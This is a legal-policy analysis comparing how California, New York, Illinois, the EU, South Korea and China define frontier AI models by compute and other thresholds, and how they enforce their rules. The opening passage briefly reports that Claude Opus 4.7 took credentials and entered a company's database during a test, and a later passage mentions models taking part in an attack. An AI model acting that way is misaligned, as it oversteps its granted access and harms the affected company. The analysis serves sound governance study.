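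SB 53's incident reporting rules have the same gap, because all their categories concern frontier models. During a test, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and got into its database. If Nesov is right that the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not have required a report even if the attack had caused a billion dollars in damage.

Anthropic itself remains covered because training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, with no time limit. Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable both passed that threshold. Anthropic must therefore keep a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, but SB 53 requires the framework to address only its frontier models. If Anthropic also promised in the framework to test its smaller models, the attorney general could argue that the promise was binding.

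A competitor that had never gone above the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, even if it had $5 billion in revenue and sold ten models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each, some as capable as Anthropic's best.

New York's RAISE Act will have much the same gaps from January. In South Korea, a model below 10^26 operations fails the first of the three conditions, so its developer has no duty under Article 32 even if the model is dangerous. But Korea's draft notice would count the computation used to prepare training data, which could cover a model that Anthropic counted as just below the threshold. The disclosure matters least in the EU, because a model trained with a fifth of the computation in California's threshold could still be in the upper tier.

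### The case for a compute threshold

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when the model has no test results or customers. This gives the developer time to hire evaluators and plan safeguards. It also gives officials notice of the model before anyone can misuse it.

A compute threshold is simple to state in a law, and most disputes about it should be easy to settle. Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is almost four times the EU threshold, so even a 30% error would not bring the model below it. Because compute is expensive, the threshold also excludes most universities and small companies without a separate exemption. Bommasani and colleagues considered compute the most attractive threshold based on a developer's costs, but they advised combining it with other measures.

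When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider simplicity, early notice, outside verification, and the thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must also align its recommendations with a federal definition where that serves the act's purposes.

A compute threshold is simple and gives early notice, but Anthropic's disclosure shows how hard it can be for outsiders to verify a model's training compute. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. If he is now right that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took fewer than 10^26, his earlier guess was more than three times too high for those models. Such estimates are difficult partly because chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so an outsider who knew exactly how many chips a company had used,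 and for how long, could still get the total wrong.

An official with access to the developer's records could do much better, so the weakness is more serious in California, where nobody routinely inspects those records, than in the EU, where the AI Office can demand them.

### Why compute can mislead

Training methods keep improving, so developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. Nesov estimates that methods available since 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, as he supposes, a developer with the new methods could match it with about 10^26. After one more improvement, an equally capable model would fall below California's threshold, and SB 53 would no longer require a transparency report for it.

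Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, suggested that cheaper computing and more investment would push more models over the threshold of 10^26 operations and bring more developers under the law than the legislature had intended. Large companies may release some models far above that threshold while other developers produce dangerous models below it.

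Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between computation and ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, but gives each the same weight as an operation in pretraining, even if it adds more ability.

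Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one, is harder for these laws to handle. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic data, some of it from GPT-4o, and reported that the small model beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions. The EU lets a developer leave the computation used to train the larger model out of the smaller model's total, while SB 53 does not address whether it counts.

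New York's legislature tried to close this gap. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Such a rule would cover a developer that distills its own model. It would be harder to enforce against a company that secretly collected a competitor's outputs, since officials would first have to prove where the training data came from.

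These objections are strongest when a law uses compute to decide whether a model is dangerous. They are weaker when the threshold only determines which developers have to check for danger, because developers can test and clear a harmless model that exceeds it. But SB 53 still does not cover a dangerous model below the threshold.

### Capability tests

A law could instead cover any model that performs well enough on a dangerous task. This would address the harm directly, and a distilled model would not be exempt just because it took little compute to train. The American framework takes this approach to hacking.

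The developer would not know whether the law applied until the model could already do the task. Any duty to protect the model's weights during training would therefore start too late. A developer that wanted to avoid the law could also test carelessly, since a poor result would keep its model exempt. Officials would need to run the tests themselves or set strict rules for them.

Tests also become outdated. Understanding AI, a newsletter about the technology, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. The practical maximum is about 93% because some of the questions contain errors. If legislators had set a threshold of 85% in 2023 to single out the leading model, it would soon have covered many ordinary ones. An agency would have to replace such a test every year or two.

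Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. His proposal concerns the pace of development, but a legislature could use the same measure to define a frontier model. An advantage of loss over a count of operations is that it reflects better training methods.

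Pre-training loss would be a poor legal definition on its own, because GPT-4o and o3 would have looked almost the same by that measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also object that developers could game it, for example by training an extremely capable model never to use the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, and so have a worse loss, without being much less useful or dangerous. Larsen et al. still support a limit on loss as one part of a larger set of rules.

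### Designation by officials

Officials who can designate models can respond to a distilled model or an unexpected test result without waiting for new legislation. The EU combines this power with a compute threshold, so most developers can predict whether they are covered, and the Commission can deal with exceptions.

Officials can designate a model only if they know it exists and have enough evidence to justify the decision. For an open model, they may get that evidence only after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Designation also gives officials discretion that they could use unfairly. The EU limits this risk with published criteria and court review, while the American test for hacking ability is classified.

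California's legislature dropped the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's scope. It may be right to keep such decisions for itself, but it meets on a fixed calendar, and a developer can release several models before a bill passes.

### Revenue and research spending

A revenue test spares small companies paperwork and is fairly easy to check against audited accounts, but it misses well-funded laboratories with little revenue. AB 1's spending test of $100 million a year is meant to cover them too.

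The largest developers would easily pass that test. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than $100 million a day, though some of it presumably went on serving customers.

Companies nearer the threshold would have more room to dispute whether they meet it. A developer could classify an engineer's salary as product maintenance, pay a partner to do the research, or keep its own research budget low by distilling a competitor's model. AB 1 reduces these problems by also keeping a compute threshold, but the strictest duties would then apply only to developers that meet both thresholds.

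### Rules for companies instead of models

Some proposals would regulate a whole company once it reaches a certain size. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Many important safety decisions concern the whole company, such as how it protects its computers, who can use unreleased models, and what happens when an employee reports a safety concern. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, since several models took part and the failures included poor communication between teams.

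A proposed California ballot initiative would have taken a similar approach. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would have created an independent AI Safety Commission with authority over "frontier AI companies", which it defined by their scale and by whether they conduct substantial AI research and development in California.

Under such a law, Anthropic could not avoid a duty by training a capable model more efficiently. But the law would have to define which companies it covers, which brings back the problems of revenue and spending tests. It could impose paperwork on a large company's harmless models and miss a small company with a dangerous one. A definition based on research in California would also give companies a reason to move that research elsewhere.

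SB 53 already combines the two approaches. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees throughout a frontier developer, while its transparency reports apply to individual models. The legislature could extend the reports to every highly capable model a frontier developer releases. That would close the gap that Anthropic's disclosure exposed, but it would not cover a company that had never passed 10^26 operations.

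### Official reviews of the thresholds

The Department of Technology accepted public comments on SB 53's definitions until 1 June 2026. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. As of August, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no completed report.

The Newsom administration's separate proposals from November call for baseline standards for "all AI companies". Read literally, that would cover thousands of businesses that SB 53 deliberately excludes, so legislators would have to decide which standards make sense for a start-up with no model of its own. The main recommendations in the Governor's announcement do not include a new compute threshold, whereas AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25.

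The Commission has kept the EU's threshold at 10^25 operations. If it changes the figure, it may well raise it, moving in the opposite direction from AB 1, because a model that barely passes the threshold today may be far behind the most advanced ones. Raising it would spare such a model's developer some work, but the Commission would have to rely more on designation to cover efficient models like those Kaplan described.

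## Attorney-general enforcement compared with a regulator

A developer whose model exceeds both California's and the EU's thresholds answers to two enforcers. California's elected attorney general has to sue the developer to enforce the state's law, while the European Commission can investigate and fine it directly. New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect on 1 January 2027, combine an attorney general with a government office that has limited powers of its own. South Korea and China rely on government agencies.

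### Powers side by side

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information before suspecting a breach | Attorney general, by subpoena | Financial-services office, by making rules | Attorney general, by subpoena | AI Office | Ministry receives safety results, but needs a suspicion or complaint to investigate | Internet regulator (CAC), before launch |
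| Who can test the model | No state official | No state official | No state official | AI Office or experts it appoints | No specific power | CAC |
| Who can stop a release | A judge, under other laws | A judge, under other laws | A judge, under other laws | Commission | Ministry | CAC |
| Who decides the penalty | A judge | A judge; the office for filing failures | A judge; the emergency agency for filing failures | Commission | Ministry | CAC and other authorities |
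| Technical staff | An AI expert and technologists (planned in 2025) | New office, funded by developers | Emergency agency, funded by developers, plus private auditors | 36 in the evaluation unit, plus outside experts | Ministry and a state AI safety institute | CAC officials and outside assessors |
| What the public learns | Safety frameworks, transparency reports | The same, plus a list of large developers | The same, plus redacted audit reports | Training-data summaries; safety summaries if needed | No required safety disclosure for frontier models | A list of approved services |

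The American federal, British and Japanese testing arrangements have no column because a developer can decline to take part.

New York's new office has less power under the statute than summaries suggest. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad, which is accurate for rulemaking. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, the office can consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks or to report what they learned after an incident.

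The office's own power to punish is narrow. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. If a developer doesn't file, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its test results.

The news site PYMNTS expects the Department of Financial Services to conduct document-heavy reviews and perhaps negotiate orders that change how developers operate, as it does in cybersecurity cases. In January 2023 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange licensed by the department, agreed to pay it a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance. AI developers do not need a license from the department, however, and the amended RAISE Act does not mention examinations.

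### Fines for a developer with $50 billion in turnover

Take a developer with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, which earns about $137 million a day. The maximum fines compare as follows:

| Regime | Maximum | Time the developer needs to earn it | Maximum fines needed to reach $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion | 11 days | 1 |
| California | $1 million per violation | 10½ minutes | 1,500 |
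| New York and Illinois | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 10½ minutes, then about half an hour | 501 |
| South Korea | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | 13 seconds | 75,000 |

A lawyers' commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) called New York's stakes "modest". They would have been modest for this company even under the bill the legislature first passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives that bill's maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, so the state would still have needed 51 violations to reach $1.5 billion.

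The EU's maximum fine can be higher than a developer's own size suggests. *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a guide from another law firm, Freshfields, reads the 3% as a share of the whole corporate group's turnover. On that reading, the maximum for Google DeepMind would be about $10.5 billion, based on its parent Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion.

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, though. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows fines of up to 4% of turnover. The largest so far, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was little more than a quarter of what the law allowed. If the Commission fined the $50 billion developer a quarter of its maximum, the fine would be $375 million. California could match that only by penalizing 375 violations.

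### Why the count of violations matters

The European Commission weighs a breach as a whole, so it does not need to decide whether a year of bad testing was one violation or 300. In the American states, the number of violations can affect the total penalty more than the amount for each violation.

Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people claim at least $1,000 per violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the state's supreme court held that White Castle broke the law every time an employee scanned a fingerprint without proper consent, not just the first time. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The next year, the legislature limited each person to a single recovery.

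No court has decided how to count violations of the frontier AI laws. Suppose a developer publishes its safety framework 100 days late. In California, the attorney general could claim one violation or 100, for a maximum penalty of $1 million or $100 million. In New York, the developer would have a good argument that it committed only one violation. The legislature set a daily penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement but not for failing to publish a framework, which suggests that it did not want the larger framework penalty to grow every day. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the same distinction.

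At $2,500 per violation under California's Unfair Competition Law, penalties would reach $1.5 billion after 600,000 violations. A company with hundreds of millions of users could conceivably reach that number if a court counted violations by user.

### Reputation, investors and private lawsuits

A $1 million penalty is unlikely to change the behavior of a company that earns that much in ten minutes. A court's finding that the company lied about safety might, because banks, hospitals and governments would read the finding before renewing their contracts. Investors would read it too, and they can sue for their losses under federal securities law if a developer with publicly traded shares misleads them about its safety tests and the share price falls when the truth comes out.

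Private lawsuits have already cost one developer as much as the EU's maximum fine in the example. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, so the total again depended on the number of works.

The frontier AI laws do little to encourage private lawsuits. New York and Illinois expressly decline to create a private right to sue over violations, and California lets only its attorney general collect SB 53's penalties. But all three leave other legal remedies in place. If a model injured someone, the victim could sue for negligence and show the jury that the developer had skipped a test promised in its own framework.

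Reputation puts less reliable pressure on developers than lawsuits do. CSIS cites a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which no company scored above 34% for the maturity of its risk management, yet customers and investors still gave these companies money. They are likely to react to a scandal they can understand, such as a hacked hospital, but much less likely to react to one involving a vague capability threshold.

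### The case for an attorney general

The simplest argument for attorney-general enforcement is cost. California already pays for an attorney general's office whose lawyers know how to investigate large companies. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's alert *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Attorney General Bonta planned in late 2025 to add an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Hiring a few specialists is much cheaper than building an AI Office. But taxpayers don't have to pay for a regulator, since New York and Illinois will charge large developers the cost of administering their laws.

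Supporters also prefer disclosure to detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than such rules can. Researchers, journalists and competitors can look for broken promises in the documents that SB 53 makes public, but not in the EU's confidential Model Reports. This is a good argument for publication but a weaker one for enforcement by attorneys general, because a legislature could require a regulator to publish the same documents.

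California also gives a developer stronger protection before it has to pay a penalty. The state must first prove its case to an independent judge, and the developer can question the state's witnesses. In the EU, a judge hears the case only if the developer appeals, and the European Commission's text of Article 101 allows the judge to raise the fine. Supporters of the EU's system can answer that specialists are better able than a general trial judge to decide whether a biological-weapons test was adequate, and that a court still makes the final decision if the developer appeals.

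The remaining arguments are that a regulator could come to share the views of the few companies it deals with, or could delay useful products while officials decide. In June 2024, for example, Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns about training on users' posts. Meta began offering the assistant there in March 2025. Europeans therefore waited longer than Americans, and it is debatable whether the nine-month delay protected anyone.

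Leaving out a regulator does not easily prevent capture, because so few people understand frontier models. Singer and colleagues note that, among the people who wrote or advised on their study of how to implement SB 53, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves are not improper, but they suggest that California will draw its experts from the same small group as the companies, with or without a new agency. An attorney general also has to win elections, and so may prefer a famous defendant to a more dangerous one.

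### The case for a regulator

An attorney general usually acts after the fact. CSIS points out that when Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, no authority could have compelled it to do so. That is still largely true in California, because a judge would need evidence that the release was unlawful. The European Commission has since gained the power to keep such a model off the EU market.

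Defenders of the California approach reply that the threat of penalties makes companies careful in advance, as it does in most areas of law. A judge can also issue a temporary order within days in an emergency. Both points are sound for ordinary business misconduct but less convincing for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, since no later penalty would repair the damage and a judge can't act on a danger that only the developer knows about.

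Under SB 53 the developer also writes the promises that the attorney general enforces, and can weaken them later. The EU gives developers some of the same freedom, but they must test their models and reduce risks whatever they have promised. SB 53's supporters can reply that publishing a weaker promise hurts the developer, since rivals, employees and reporters will notice. That matters for the best-known companies, but much less for one that few people watch.

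The third problem is gathering evidence. Under the European Commission's text of Article 92, the AI Office can demand access to the model itself, while Bonta has to rely on subpoenas, which he says produced little from OpenAI. The final version of New York's law gives its attorney general less access to evidence than the original act would have. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the original would have let her see developers' unredacted safety protocols, while the final version sends safety reports to the new office. The office must consider sharing incident reports and internal-use summaries with her, but can decline.

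Once an American lawsuit survives its first challenges, the state's lawyers can usually question engineers and executives under oath and read their internal messages. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission obtain documents and access models, but not take sworn testimony. The attorney general may therefore learn more than the Commission, although probably a year or more later.

Illinois tries to solve the evidence problem by requiring independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent firm every year, show it all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The developer can insist that auditors read sensitive files on its premises and take no copies. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law and assess in detail the company's internal controls.

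One weakness is that the developer redacts the audit report before sending it to the attorney general and the emergency agency, and the act lets them see the report on request "with redactions". The attorney general would probably need a subpoena to read the rest, and might not know if the most important page was missing. Still, he will start with far more information than Bonta has. Illinois also requires developers to send incident reports directly to the attorney general within 72 hours.

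The two models can overlap, because a law can give an attorney general much of a regulator's job. A 2025 draft of SB 53, outlined in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025), would have had California's attorney general receive and review incident reports and update parts of the law.

### Evidence from privacy and platform law

California has already used both kinds of enforcement for its Consumer Privacy Act. The attorney general began enforcing the act in July 2020. That November, voters created a separate regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, to enforce it as well.

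The size of the penalties hardly changed. By the end of 2025 the attorney general's largest settlement under the act was $1.55 million, with the health website Healthline, and the agency's largest fine was $1.35 million, against the retailer Tractor Supply. Both work with the same small maximums per violation. The attorney general also got results without fines. In 2021 his office said that 75% of the businesses it had warned fixed their problems within 30 days. The agency's main addition was a set of detailed requirements for risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, which took effect in January 2026, more than five years after voters created the agency.

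Texas shows how much an attorney general can obtain when the law allows large penalties. Its biometric privacy law permits up to $25,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce it. In July 2024, Meta settled a facial recognition case for $1.4 billion, slightly more than the biggest GDPR fine, less than two and a half years after the state sued. But enforcement depends on one elected official's priorities, and Texas had the law for more than a decade before its attorney general first sued under it.

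Attorneys general can also act together. In 2022 Google paid $391.5 million to 40 states over misleading statements about location tracking. The law firm Benesch observes that attorneys general can use existing consumer-protection laws against AI companies. A similar group, including states that have no frontier AI law, could therefore bring a case over false safety claims.

European regulators have imposed more in total, about €5.9 billion in GDPR fines between May 2018 and January 2025, but they aren't especially fast. Ireland's regulator took almost three years to decide the Meta case, and the Commission took two years to fine X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Companies that appeal Irish fines do not have to pay until the courts have ruled, so companies have paid less than the announced fines.

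Regulators have done much better at stopping products. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over a feature that paid users to watch videos, and threatened to suspend the feature. TikTok suspended it in the EU two days later and in August made a binding promise not to bring it back. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. These cases are a better guide to frontier AI than the fines, because officials worried about a dangerous model will mainly want it offline. The risk is that an official who is wrong can cut off millions of people just as quickly.

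The California comparison suggests that having a regulator enforce SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million, instead of the attorney general, would achieve little. To make a larger difference, the legislature would have to raise the maximum penalty or give the regulator different powers, such as testing models and suspending releases.

### One set of documents for several regimes

Developers increasingly write one main safety framework and adapt it for each government. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 names both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. CSIS cites Oxford research that found the Code's measures substantially aligned with the frameworks companies had already published, so combining them requires little rewriting.

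The three state laws are even easier to combine because they share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that they have effectively created a national standard, because developers will operate the same models throughout the country. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says only that they could. Where the laws differ slightly, a developer is better off writing its framework for the stricter state. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so a framework that satisfies New York should satisfy California, but the reverse may not be true.

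Some filings will remain separate. New York and Illinois require their own disclosure statements, Illinois also requires an independent audit and machine-readable test summaries, and the EU's Code requires a full Model Report. Even a future federal reporting system might not replace all of these. A developer using such a system could stop filing separate incident reports in California, but would have to send New York copies of its federal reports. Illinois would accept the federal system only if it also required independent audits.

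If a developer uses a shared framework and falsely claims in one published document that it follows it, the developer could violate all three state laws at once. Once all the laws are in force, the combined maximum penalty would be $3 million for the first violation and $7 million for the next. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the public framework general and put the details in the confidential report for Brussels.

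That would make outside researchers' work harder, but it might not protect the company from Attorney General Bonta. A developer keeps its own copy of anything it sends to the AI Office, and California can subpoena that copy.
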